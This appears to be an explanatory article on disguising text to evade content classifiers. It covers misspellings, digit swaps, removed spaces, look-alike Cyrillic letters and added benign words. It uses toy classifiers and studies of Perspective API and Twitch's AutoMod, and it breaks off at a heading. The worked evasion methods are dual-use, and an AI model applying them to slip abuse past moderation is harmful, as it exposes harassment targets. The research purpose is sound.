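# Text obfuscation against content classifiers: altered characters, substituted words and added noise

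## Content classifiers and what obfuscation does to them

A content classifier is a program that scores a text for a category, such as spam or toxicity, and acts when the score passes a threshold. Email providers use classifiers to filter junk, social media companies use them to remove or demote abusive posts, and some universities use them to look for machine-written essays. Text obfuscation is the practice of changing a text's form so that a classifier misclassifies it but its intended readers still understand it. People do this by altering letters, swapping words or adding harmless words around the message. Researchers also obfuscate text to test how far they can trust a classifier.

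The effect of obfuscation depends partly on whether a person reviews the text after the classifier scores it. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, describes TikTok's move to "AI-first" moderation and the reduction in its human staff. If no person checks the result, an abusive message that the classifier misses stays up, and a harmless one that it flags by mistake may stay down.

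### From stored characters to a decision

A computer stores the message "You are an idiot" as sixteen code points, one for each letter and space. Code points are the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters, such as 89 for the capital Y and 111 for the o. The shapes on the screen come from a font and do not affect the classifier's score. Two characters that look the same to a reader can have different code points, and a program then treats them as different characters, just as it does a and b.

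Most classifiers first normalise the text, which means rewriting it in a standard form. The simplest kind of normalisation is lower-casing, which turns the capital Y (89) into a small y (121) so that "You" and "you" count as the same word. The program next splits the text into tokens, the units it will process, which may be words, pieces of words, characters or bytes. If the tokens are whole words, the message becomes "you", "are", "an" and "idiot". The program then computes features from the tokens. A feature is any property of the input that affects the score, such as the presence of a particular word. A formula turns the features into a score, which the program compares with the threshold. The platform decides what to do with a message that scores above the threshold. It can delete the message, hold it for a moderator or show it to fewer people.

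An invented classifier, far simpler than most in service, makes the arithmetic visible:

score = sigmoid(−2 + sum of word weights)

The classifier gives "you" a weight of 0.5, "idiot" a weight of 4 and every other word a weight of 0. It lower-cases the text, adds up the weights, counting a word each time it occurs, and subtracts 2. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The sigmoid turns 0 into exactly 0.5, so the classifier flags a message, which requires a score above 0.5, when the weights add up to more than 2.

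| Message | Sum of weights | After subtracting 2 | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | flagged |
| You are a muppet | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 | passed |
| He should never have called you an idiot | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | flagged |
| Dostoevsky wrote The Idiot | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | flagged |
| If you think you can, you will, and you know you will | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | flagged |

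The last three rows are false positives, harmless texts that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would stop it from flagging the novel and the pep talk, but no threshold can separate the words of comfort in the third row from the insult, because both get the same score. The classifier misses "muppet", a mild British insult, because the word has no weight.

Someone who wants to send the original insult can lower its score in three ways. The first is to change the characters in the offending word while keeping it readable, as in "id1ot". The token "idiot" then never appears, and the score falls to 0.18. The second is to substitute a word that means the same to the reader, such as "muppet", which also lowers the score to 0.18. The third is to keep the word and offset it by adding words with negative weights. This classifier has no such words, so padding adds zero to the total.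 If training had given "thanks" a weight of −1, though, adding it three times after the insult would bring the total to −0.5 and the score to 0.38. Real classifiers that learn their weights from examples usually do have features with negative weights.

### What each kind of classifier depends on

The oldest design is the word list. The program flags any message that contains an entry from the list, so its decision depends on an exact match between stored characters. A list is quick to run and easy to correct, and its mistakes are easy to explain. Some lists match strings of letters rather than whole words, so they also flag harmless words that contain a forbidden one. Early web filters blocked the name of the English town of Penistone for this reason.

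Linear word-count models, the family to which the invented classifier belongs, replace the yes-or-no list with a weight for each word. In practice, a training procedure sets the weights using thousands of messages that people have labelled, and raises the weight of words that turn up mostly in the bad ones. The score depends on which words occur and how often, but not on their order, so "an idiot you are" and "are you an idiot" get the same score. The model can pick up a suspicious combination of words even if none of them would belong on a list. Harmless words also affect the score, so they can outweigh the bad ones.

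A neural classifier typically splits text into subword tokens. Its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of fragments, chosen by their frequency in a large body of text, so a common word usually has its own token while a rare or misspelt one breaks into several. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and successive layers adjust each list according to the surrounding tokens. A final step reduces the lists to a score. The word "idiot" can therefore affect the score differently in "you are an idiot" and "he should never have called you an idiot". But the model's features are whatever patterns helped to predict the labels in training, not ones a person chose, and some are crude. An unusual spelling also produces a different sequence of fragments, which the training examples may seldom have paired with the label "toxic".

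Newer systems use a language model as the moderator. The operator writes a policy in ordinary prose, gives it to the model with the message, and asks for a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma were built to work this way. The decision depends on the wording of the policy as well as on the message and what the model learned from its general training. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, consider the written policy an improvement because it states what the classifier is supposed to detect, but they point out that it also lets whoever writes the prompt define toxicity.

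Deployed systems often chain several of these together, and outsiders can only infer the parts from how they behave. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the machine-learning tool that filters live chat on the streaming platform Twitch. They set up channels that nobody else could see and sent in more than 107,000 comments from four collections of hateful and harmless text. Some messages vanished before they reached AutoMod, and since most of those contained particular slurs, the researchers suspect that a word list stands in front of it. AutoMod itself, at its strictest setting, caught only 22 per cent of the hateful comments overall. The team then took 110 hateful messages that had got through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the names of the groups they attacked with slurs against those groups. AutoMod blocked all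 110, and since the messages were already hateful before the change, the slurs evidently triggered the blocking.

Shukla and colleagues also checked whether one message affected how AutoMod treated the next. They sent 100 hateful comments, then sent the same comments mixed with 100 harmless ones, and AutoMod blocked the same 35 hateful comments both times. Like the invented classifier, AutoMod scores each message in isolation. Several recent language models, given only Twitch's published guidelines and the comment, caught a considerably larger share of the hateful material.

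### Two conditions for success

Obfuscation works when it changes the classifier's decision without changing what the reader understands. Doing both at once is difficult, though either is easy alone. For example, deleting an insult or typing nonsense changes the decision, and a reader will understand an insult that is written plainly.

The usual measure, the evasion rate, covers only the first half. It is the share of texts caught in their original form that the classifier misses after obfuscation. If a classifier catches 80 out of 100 insults, but only 20 of those 80 after they are altered, the evasion rate is 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent. This rate leaves out the 20 insults that the classifier missed in their original form. For a classifier as weak as AutoMod, that omission is large, because it missed most of the hateful comments in the audit even without obfuscation.

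Research papers more often report an "attack success rate", which *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) defines as the percentage of inputs for which an attack can find an altered version that succeeds. The two figures are closely related, but an automatic attack may try hundreds of versions of a sentence against the classifier, and the sentence counts as a success if any one of them gets through. A person who posts once gets only one of those tries and sees no score beforehand.

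Neither figure takes into account whether readers think the altered text still means the same thing, which can greatly change the result. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) tested a widely used word-substitution method against classifiers of the time. They then showed samples of up to 100 pairs of original and altered texts to five people with native or near-native English. Each judge rated how similar the two meanings were on a scale of 1 to 4, and a pair counted as similar if the average was at least 2.5. On a set of hateful tweets, the method's success rate was 69.1 per cent when judged only by the classifier's decisions, but 27.0 per cent once the researchers discounted altered texts that no longer meant the same. The rate fell from 75.4 to 20.4 per cent on offensive tweets, and from 90.5 to 7.2 per cent on restaurant and shop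 reviews.

The collapse happened because the method relied on a program to check that meaning was preserved. The program turned each sentence into a list of numbers and compared the lists, and it had learned those numbers largely from the contexts in which words appear. Opposites appear in much the same contexts, so "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" came out 0.90 similar on a scale where 1 means identical. An attack that turns praise into complaint does change the classifier's decision, but the new decision is correct. Herel and colleagues proposed their own replacement for the check, and by their own count it did better, at 65.6 per cent against 45.9 on the hateful tweets, but did not eliminate the problem.

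A larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), supports the same conclusion. In it, 378 people labelled film and service reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews were untouched, and others had been altered by one of nine word-substitution methods. Participants gave the original label to 88.78 per cent of the untouched texts and 71.86 per cent of the altered ones. Because readers disagreed with the original label on about one in nine untouched texts, a fair test has to compare the two figures. For two of the nine methods, agreement was only 55.4 per cent, little better than chance.

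Both studies used automatic attacks on models that are now several generations old, so their percentages can't be used to judge a present-day moderator. Their argument about measurement still applies to any test that counts only the classifier's mistakes.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also require an altered text to look natural. Their participants recognised 60.3 per cent of the altered texts as the work of a computer. Whether that counts as failure depends on the writer's purpose. A phishing email that looks odd is unlikely to deceive its target, but an insult spelt with a digit in the middle can still offend despite looking odd.

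An evasion rate should be reported with the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. A classifier that flagged every message would have an evasion rate of zero and would be useless, so a lower evasion rate does little to show that a defence works unless the false positive rate is reported too. The Twitch audit is one of the few to measure both on a working system. Shukla and colleagues had a language model make small changes to 50 sensitive fragments, such as altered spellings or extra punctuation. AutoMod caught all the originals but only 4 per cent of the versions altered with the most effective type of change, an evasion rate of 96 per cent. It still caught nearly every altered form of a few very common slurs. The language model also wrote educational or affirming sentences, of the sort that Twitch's own guidelines allow, around 20 sensitive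 terms that were not slurs. AutoMod flagged 89.5 per cent of those sentences at a middling setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest.

Those last two figures come from sentences written to trigger the filter, so they don't show how often it blocks ordinary chat. Across all the harmless comments in the four collections, the false positive rate was about 16 per cent, ranging from 2 per cent in one collection to 41 per cent in another built to fool classifiers. The tool still missed most of the hate and blocked a good deal of harmless talk, as one would expect from a classifier that depends heavily on particular words.

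### Who disguises text, and why

Spammers obfuscate their text because a message in the junk folder earns them nothing. Harassers want their target to read the abuse, so they need a disguise that the target can see through. Extremist groups also benefit when outsiders miss the code, because using it then shows who belongs to the group. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes how far-right accounts on TikTok use emojis, numbers and symbols both to mark membership and to escape moderation.

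Many people who obfuscate have nothing to hide from their readers but fear a false positive. Tanaya Narendra, a doctor who teaches sexual health on Instagram, told Hindustan Times in August 2026 that Meta had flagged a handful of her videos and stopped recommending her account to people who did not already follow it. She changed her vocabulary rather than spend time on appeals, and her subtitles now spell "sex" as "seggs". She dislikes this because, as a doctor, she advises people to use the proper words for the body without shame. Arpit Sharma, who makes videos about Indian politics, told the paper that he had lost two of them after criticising a politician and now edits every script with a possible takedown in mind. He also worries about the Indian government, which can legally have posts blocked.

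The fear has some basis. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes its own experience in *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026). One of its staff explained in a video how to avoid false claims about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok's automated system removed the video for allegedly breaking the rules on violent and criminal behaviour, and TikTok rejected the appeal. It restored the video and admitted a moderation error only after the charity published its complaint, a remedy most users do not have.

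Algospeak, a term coined around 2021, refers to the respellings, euphemisms and code words that social media users adopt to avoid real or supposed automated moderation. The standard example is "unalive" for "kill", which has spread to some offline settings, according to a Scientific American article about the linguist Adam Aleksic and his book on algospeak. Newsrooms use algospeak too. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle explains that her team disguises words with symbols, numbers and asterisks because TikTok had flagged its reports on subjects such as drug policy. The team avoids euphemisms because they tend to belong to one language or group, and Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages. A word with an asterisk in it is still recognisable to anyone who already knew the word. The American comedian Alex Pearlman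 instead used a code name for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, "the Island Man", but told the BBC that a large part of his audience does not know whom he means.

The platforms deny that any of this is necessary. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) quotes a YouTube spokesman as saying that the company "does not have a list of banned or restricted words", and Meta and TikTok gave the BBC the same answer. Creators tend not to believe them. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a company could truthfully deny keeping a list while running a classifier in which a few words nearly always decide the result. The invented classifier contains only weights, yet the single word "idiot" is enough to get any message flagged.

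The creators may still have guessed the wrong words. In August 2025 thousands of people posted about a music festival in Los Angeles that did not exist. "Festival" was code for protests against immigration raids, which they believed the platforms would suppress if named. Aleksic found no evidence that the platforms had been doing so. The joke drew people in, and the "festival" videos spread further than plain reports of the protests, which convinced many people that the plain reports had been suppressed. Researchers use the term "algorithmic imaginary" for this effect, in which beliefs about the algorithm change how people behave and so change what it promotes. BBC News also lists reasons to suspect suppression, including that Meta openly limited political content between 2023 and 2025.

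Algospeak is poor evidence of how classifiers behave. A creator who changes a word and sees the video do well has no identical video with the original word for comparison. "None of us know what works", one creator told the BBC. For a controlled test, a researcher needs a classifier that accepts both versions and returns a score for each.

### Perspective API and its closure

For most of the past decade, the classifier researchers used for this purpose was Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) A user sent it a short text and received a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defined as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. To train it, Google and Jigsaw collected millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them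 on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy".

It became widely used because it was free, fast and easy to use. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* was among its users. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it and 18 critiqued it. The rest used it to measure text: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter the text that companies train language models on, and 61 to grade those models' output.

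Tests with altered text began almost at once. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) took sample phrases from Perspective's website, modified them slightly and recorded the score before and after, a design that many later papers copied. Publishers could also show commenters the score as they typed, to encourage second thoughts, but someone could use the same feedback to reword an insult until the score dropped. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports, from a preliminary check, that the service had not significantly improved since that first test. It also reports that Google advised against using the software for automated moderation, because "the models make too many errors".

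According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled Perspective scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, a mixture no real forum resembles, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that a comment has a 70% probability of being toxic. Researchers had to choose a threshold to turn the scores into yes-or-no labels. Many used 0.7, others used different values, and often they did not report which. The evasion rate depends directly on this threshold, since an alteration that lowers a score from 0.92 to 0.6 counts as an evasion at 0.7 but as a failure at 0.5.

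Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time, because slurs and code words change, but didn't give the versions names that a paper could cite. This made results from different years hard to compare. Hartmann and colleagues cite one measurement on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models continue them offensively. When other researchers rescored the collection with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49 per cent in the number labelled toxic. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. In a study of obfuscation, a shift of that size would roughly halve the number of texts "caught in their original form", which is the denominator of the evasion rate. Two papers that applied the same alteration to the same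 texts a few years apart could therefore report different rates.

Published evasion rates against Perspective will soon be impossible to check by rerunning the tests. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate product of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have responded by publishing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections, with identifiers but not the texts themselves. Researchers will be able to look up how one late version of Perspective scored a given comment, but they cannot use the archive to score newly obfuscated text or to recover the model that produced the 2017 results.

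None of the obvious successors to Perspective is a direct replacement. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers seven languages where Perspective covered eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, but OpenAI can likewise change the underlying model without changing its name. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new projects use models with public weights and clearly marked versions, so that later researchers can test the same altered sentence on the same classifier.

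## Misspelled, scrambled and split words

Misspelling a word is the easiest way to disguise it. A writer can swap two letters, drop or double one, replace one with a digit or symbol, respell the word by its sound, or type a dot or space in the middle. Deleting the spaces between words hides where each word begins and ends. Readers can see these changes but still understand the message because they work out each word from its look, its sound and the rest of the sentence, which many classifiers can't do.

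### What the classifier receives

Any misspelling of "idiot", however slight, lowers the invented classifier's score from 0.92 to 0.18, as "id1ot" did. Deleting the spaces lowers it to 0.12, because "youareanidiot" is a single unlisted word, so the message also loses the 0.5 for "you".

Character-level models have no list of words. Many count character n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive characters. With # standing for a space or the edge of the message, "idiot" contains five trigrams, or runs of three: #id, idi, dio, iot and ot#. Suppose a second invented classifier gives each of these a weight of 0.8, for a total of 4, and gives the trigram "you" a weight of 0.5. The plain insult scores 0.92, as before. A misspelling removes only the trigrams that overlap the change, and the classifier still flags the message if two of the five remain.

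| Change | Spelling | Word model receives | Subword model receives (one possible split) | Trigrams left | Trigram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | idiot | idiot | idiot | 5 | 0.92 |
| Letters swapped | idoit | an unlisted word | ido + it | 1 | 0.33 |
| Letter dropped | idot | an unlisted word | id + ot | 2 | 0.52 |
| Letter repeated | idiiot | an unlisted word | idi + iot | 4 | 0.85 |
| Digit for a letter | id1ot | an unlisted word | id + 1 + ot | 2 | 0.52 |
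| Respelled by sound | idyot | an unlisted word | idy + ot | 2 | 0.52 |
| Dot inside | id.iot | two unlisted words, or "idiot" | id + . + iot | 3 | 0.71 |
| Space inside | id iot | two unlisted words | id + iot | 3 | 0.71 |
| Spaces removed | youareanidiot | one unlisted word | you + are + an + idiot | 4 | 0.85 |

The effect of a dot inside "idiot" on a word model depends on how the program treats punctuation. Some programs replace the dot with a space, which splits the word in two. Others delete it before dividing the text into words, which restores "idiot", so the disguise fails.

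The trigram classifier catches every change except the swap, but it also flags more harmless messages. "You are a patriot" contains "iot" and "ot#", so it scores 0.52, the same as "You are an id1ot". "You are using an idiom" scores 0.71. Training would normally correct these mistakes by giving negative weights to trigrams such as "rio" and "iom", but only if the words "patriot" and "idiom" appeared often enough in the training examples.

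### What survives in the fragments

Subword models fall between the other two designs, because the pieces of a misspelt word may or may not affect the classifier's score. Suppose training on misspelt insults had given a subword version of the invented classifier a weight of 1 for "idi" and 1.2 for "iot". "You are an idiiot" would then total 2.7 and score 0.67, enough to be flagged. If only "idi" had a weight, the score would be 0.38. A neural classifier has no fixed weight for each piece, but the effect of each piece similarly depends on training.

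Some fragments are so rare in training data that a model learns almost nothing about them. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is normally one token but splits into "ass" and "sembly" when an extra s is added. A typo in a harmless word can therefore also produce a rude one in a classifier's input. Vocabularies contain pieces like "sembly" because the usual method builds long tokens by joining shorter ones, then keeps the shorter ones even if they hardly ever occur alone. In the paper's tests, small errors of this kind in the question cut the accuracy of Qwen-3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, by 1.78 per cent, and of the larger Qwen-3-32B by 0.98 per cent. Removing the leftover pieces from the vocabulary reduced those losses to 0.82 and 0.29 per cent.

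Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared misspellings with missing words. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the others unchanged, but changing one character makes the program split the whole word into tokens again. When they corrupted equal shares of characters and words, the character errors changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much. They then tested how well similarity ratings from nine models that turn sentences into lists of numbers agreed with people's ratings. The scores fell roughly as e^(−kε), where ε is the share of characters or words corrupted. Across the nine models, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for missing words and between 5.68 and 8.70 for characters replaced at random. By this formula, a model keeps 85 to 87 per cent of its original score when a tenth of the words are missing, but 42 to 57 per cent when a tenth of the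 characters are wrong.

Part of that gap comes from how the test counts damage. Replacing one character in ten spoils about 41 per cent of five-letter words, and by the same formula deleting 41 per cent of the words would leave 53 to 56 per cent of the score. So for these models, a random wrong letter in a word did almost as much damage as deleting the word. The value of k also varied widely between models. Different vocabularies break the same misspelling differently, so a spelling that gets past one classifier may fail against another. Tao and colleagues found that models with the same tokeniser, the program that splits the text, differed much less, and that a character-level model held up well. They measured judgements of similarity rather than toxicity, so their figures can't be read as evasion rates.

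*TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, had similar results. Tokenisers that keep whole words together tended to be more fragile, because one wrong character turns a familiar word into an unfamiliar combination of tokens. Those with smaller units split the text more consistently.

A model can still understand text split into unusual tokens if the characters are intact. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested an earlier Qwen model on a Chinese multiple-choice exam, first with normal tokens and then with the text split into single characters. The score fell only from 77.8 to 74.2. Misspellings are harder for a model to handle because they change the letters as well as how the word is split into tokens.

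*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites a 2020 finding that two older methods of representing words as numbers both handled emotional spellings such as "sooorry" well. One of them stores each word whole, so it can only have learned "sooorry" if the spelling appeared often in its training data. By the same logic, a disguised spelling that becomes popular will eventually appear in the training data as a word in its own right.

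### Joined and split words: experiments from 2018

*All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) reports the starkest contrast between classifiers that read words and those that read characters. The experiments used seven hate-speech classifiers rebuilt from four earlier papers. Two counted sequences of one to five characters and were trained on Wikipedia editors' discussions, with about 13,600 personal attacks and 102,000 ordinary comments. The other five read whole words and were trained on collections of tweets. None used subword tokens, and all were small by present standards, so the results are of historical interest.

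The team altered the hateful texts in each test set and recorded the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were hateful. F1 ranges from 0 for a classifier that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect one. CNN+GRU and LSTM in the table are neural networks that process a text in order.

| Classifier and training data | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Digits for letters | Space inside words | Spaces removed |
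|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters: logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Characters: multilayer perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Words: CNN+GRU, hateful tweets against all others | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Words: CNN+GRU, racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Words: CNN+GRU, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
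| Words: LSTM, racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Words: logistic regression, hateful, offensive and ordinary tweets | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

With the spaces gone, a word model receives the entire comment as one unknown token. It therefore classifies every such comment the same way, regardless of content, and the class depends on what it learned about unknown tokens in training. These five models had evidently learned to treat them as harmless. The same association had already made one of the networks seem unusually good at telling merely offensive tweets from hateful ones. Gröndahl and colleagues noticed that over 40 per cent of the words in an average offensive tweet were missing from its vocabulary.

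A designer could treat unknown words as suspicious instead. If the invented classifier gave every unlisted word a weight of 2, "You are an idiiot" would score 0.62 and be flagged. But "You are Siobhan" would be flagged too, unless the list included Irish names.

Adding spaces inside words did not lower the character models' scores, but removing spaces did. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that this is because many useful n-grams mark the start or end of a word, and deleting the spaces destroys all of them. When they removed the spaces from the training texts as well as the test texts, the character models scored 0.72 to 0.74, close to their original 0.75. The same training did not help the word models, which learned only the exact comments they were trained on, and their scores stayed between 0.00 and 0.02.

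The character models were trained on Wikipedia and the word models on Twitter, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reading characters. The training data clearly mattered, since the same CNN+GRU design scored 0.43 on one set of tweets with spaces inserted and 0.04 on another. The word models' drop to zero is easier to attribute to design, because it happened on every Twitter collection and follows from how a word model splits text.

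Subword models avoid this collapse because they can split "youareanidiot" into pieces that are in their vocabulary. But many vocabularies have one token for a word that follows a space and another for the same letters in the middle of a string. The pieces may therefore look right to a person but be rarer in the model's training data than the normal words.

### Misspellings and Perspective API

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* brought the problem to public attention. On 24 February 2017 the researchers altered the offending words in nine rude sample phrases by doubling a letter, swapping two, or inserting dots or spaces. The originals had scored 79 to 91 per cent for toxicity, and the altered versions scored 2 to 20 per cent. Adding an i to "idiot" lowered the toxicity score of a remark about climate change from 84 to 20 per cent.

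All nine altered phrases would have passed at any threshold in common use. But nine phrases are too few to measure how often the method works, and the researchers could keep trying until a version scored low enough. Random misspellings were less successful. Perspective gave most misspelt and random words a score of 34 per cent, and it was "somewhat robust" when the researchers altered toxic words at random. A misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in another, which suggests that the model of the time had learned to base much of its judgement on individual words.

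The same altered phrases worked less well when Gröndahl and colleagues entered them again a year later. The nine phrases scored between 0.38 and 0.94, with eight above 0.5 and six at 0.7 or higher. Perspective had evidently changed, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had become better at misspellings in general or had only learned these ones.

Two later papers appear to disagree about how much Perspective improved. *All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) reports that the phrases from 2017 now receive high scores, which makes the original attack "futile". The web pages it cites date from 2019 or earlier, so it probably describes the Perspective of that time. *Not-in-Perspective* found no significant improvement. It appeared in February 2026 but also seems to rest on older work, since its web references are dated 2022.

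Kahu and Ahuja applied misspellings to a collection of 20,705 tweets, counting a tweet as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.66. Typing errors in up to two words moved 31.2 per cent of the tweets out of the toxic band, and removing the spaces moved 79.8 per cent. Both percentages are shares of the whole collection, including tweets that were never in the toxic band, so the evasion rates were at least that high. New examples of this kind therefore still worked, although old ones had stopped working. For another 3.6 per cent of the tweets without spaces, Perspective returned a message that it needed more training data for the language instead of a score. The only check on meaning was a class presentation, at which the students agreed that the altered sentences were still hateful.

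*Not-in-Perspective* tested negation, not misspellings. It inserted the word "not" before rude words, as in "you are not an idiot", in the nine phrases from 2017 and in 800 sentences from public toxicity data, then checked whether the score fell below 0.5. Perspective rated only 0.3 per cent of the 800 as non-toxic. The 2017 paper included a similar test, separate from the misspellings, in which the negated phrases scored between 65 and 84 per cent. Inserting "not" exposes false positives, the opposite mistake to missing a disguised insult. Both papers can therefore be right: Perspective learned to recognise some published misspellings but continued to ignore negation. Neither paper establishes how the 2026 version handles a misspelt insult, and little time remains to test it before the service closes.

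### Altered words on Twitch

In the Twitch audit, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025, Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, alter 50 sensitive fragments in six ways each. AutoMod caught all 50 in their original form. It caught 42 per cent of the phonetic respellings, 22 per cent of the fragments split by spaces, 20 per cent of those broken up by punctuation and 14 per cent of those that combined two or more changes. It caught 4 per cent of the fragments with letters masked by symbols and none of those spelt backwards.

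With 50 sentences of each type, 2 per cent is a single message, so the difference between spaces and punctuation means nothing. The gap between respelling and masking, 21 messages against 2, is harder to attribute to chance. It fits the idea that a classifier retains more of the signal when more of the letters remain, since the audit's example of a phonetic respelling only doubles a letter. But Twitch could get the same result by listing common respellings, and an outside test can't distinguish the two explanations.

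Two features of the design make the evasion rates less certain. The researchers told GPT-4o to write a different sentence for each version, so the surrounding words changed along with the spelling. They also didn't test whether readers could still understand the altered fragments. Backwards spelling always evaded detection, but it would be of little use to a harasser if chat users couldn't read it at a glance.

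### Machine errors and human spellings

The misspellings in most of these experiments came from a program or from researchers' trial and error. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead collected spellings that people actually use. Its system, ANTHRO, extracted more than 600,000 of them from 18 million sentences, mostly from abusive sources such as hateful comments on Reddit and news sites.

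ANTHRO finds these spellings by sound. It builds on Soundex, an old method of indexing surnames that gives Smith and Smyth the same code, S530. ANTHRO's version also recognises visual substitutions, such as a digit in place of a letter, and preserves more of the beginning of the word. It treats two spellings as versions of the same word if they share a code and differ by only a few characters, so "idyot" and "idiiot" would both be grouped with "idiot".

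The spellings collected from people are more varied than the machine-made ones. People hyphenate words, repeat letters, and capitalize letters in the middle of a word to add an insult, as in "democRATs". Readers still recognize the word, and lower-casing the input restores the ordinary spelling but removes the insult. Perspective and some neural models distinguish capitals from lower-case letters, so they treat "democRATs" and "democrats" as different strings.

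Le and colleagues tested how realistic machine-made errors are by searching for them in real comments. Among the older methods, TextBugger, a well-known program from 2018 that imitates typing errors, did best. Of its altered versions of five offensive words, 51.6 per cent had been used by at least 50 different people on Reddit. Of its versions of about 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1 per cent appeared anywhere in 34 million news comments. The figures for ANTHRO were 82.4 and 55.7 per cent. ANTHRO has an advantage because it only suggests spellings that somebody has typed, but the comparison still shows that people rarely or never make many of TextBugger's errors.

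Human judges also preferred ANTHRO's versions, both for keeping the meaning and for looking human-written. Machine-generated misspellings often produced another real word, such as "garage" for "garbage" or "dub" for "dumb", which removed the insult. ANTHRO still succeeded almost as often as TextBugger, with success rates of 71 to 93 per cent compared with 72 to 94 on classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa, two standard language models of the period. A spelling corrector was also less effective against the human spellings.

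Le and colleagues then built a classifier that reads only the sound codes. ANTHRO's respellings, which preserve the sound, succeeded against it no more than 15 per cent of the time. When they added TextBugger's errors, which often change the sound, the success rate rose as high as 92 per cent. Reading sounds protects against respelling, much as reading characters protects against inserted spaces, because the change leaves the classifier's features alone. Neither method protects against changes that alter those features.

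Their results on Perspective also show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Perspective caught about 95 per cent of 200 toxic comments when they were unaltered. It caught 90 per cent when a quarter of each comment was replaced with randomly chosen human spellings, and 82 per cent when half was replaced. When a program searched through both human and machine spellings for those that lowered the score most, Perspective caught only 12 per cent. The random test is much closer to what happens when someone posts once.

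Spellings change, so a fixed collection goes out of date. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Yiran and colleagues, 2023) turned the method into a searchable database that adds new spellings from Twitter and Reddit. It holds over two million spellings, grouped under more than 400,000 sounds. Researchers can use it to look up the variants of a word, restore altered text or test a classifier with spellings that people have actually used. In one such test, Perspective's accuracy fell by nearly 10 per cent when a quarter of the text was altered, a somewhat larger drop than in the earlier experiment.

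Adding the database's altered spellings to a search for tweets raised the share that were negative in tone. For tweets from November 2021 containing the word "democrats", the share rose from 67 to 87 per cent. It also rose for "republicans", from 66 to 84 per cent, and for "vaccine", from 46 to 61 per cent. Le and colleagues suggest that a classifier could treat an altered spelling as evidence in itself. That would help it to catch disguised abuse, but it would also count against harmless posts, such as those of the doctor who writes "seggs" in her subtitles.

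## Look-alike and invisible characters

Readers can see that "id1ot" is misspelt, but some changes to the stored text don't change what appears on the screen. The Latin a used in English has the code point 97, and the Cyrillic а used in Russian has the code point 1072. Most fonts draw the two letters the same way. An English word typed with the Cyrillic letter looks normal to a reader, but a program that compares code points treats it as a different word. Several other letters have Cyrillic look-alikes, so two strings can look identical but share few code points.

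Replacing a letter in "idiot" with a Cyrillic look-alike affects the invented classifier just as a misspelling does, but the reader doesn't notice the change. The same replacement in "are" or "an" would not change the score, because neither word has any weight.

### What the program receives

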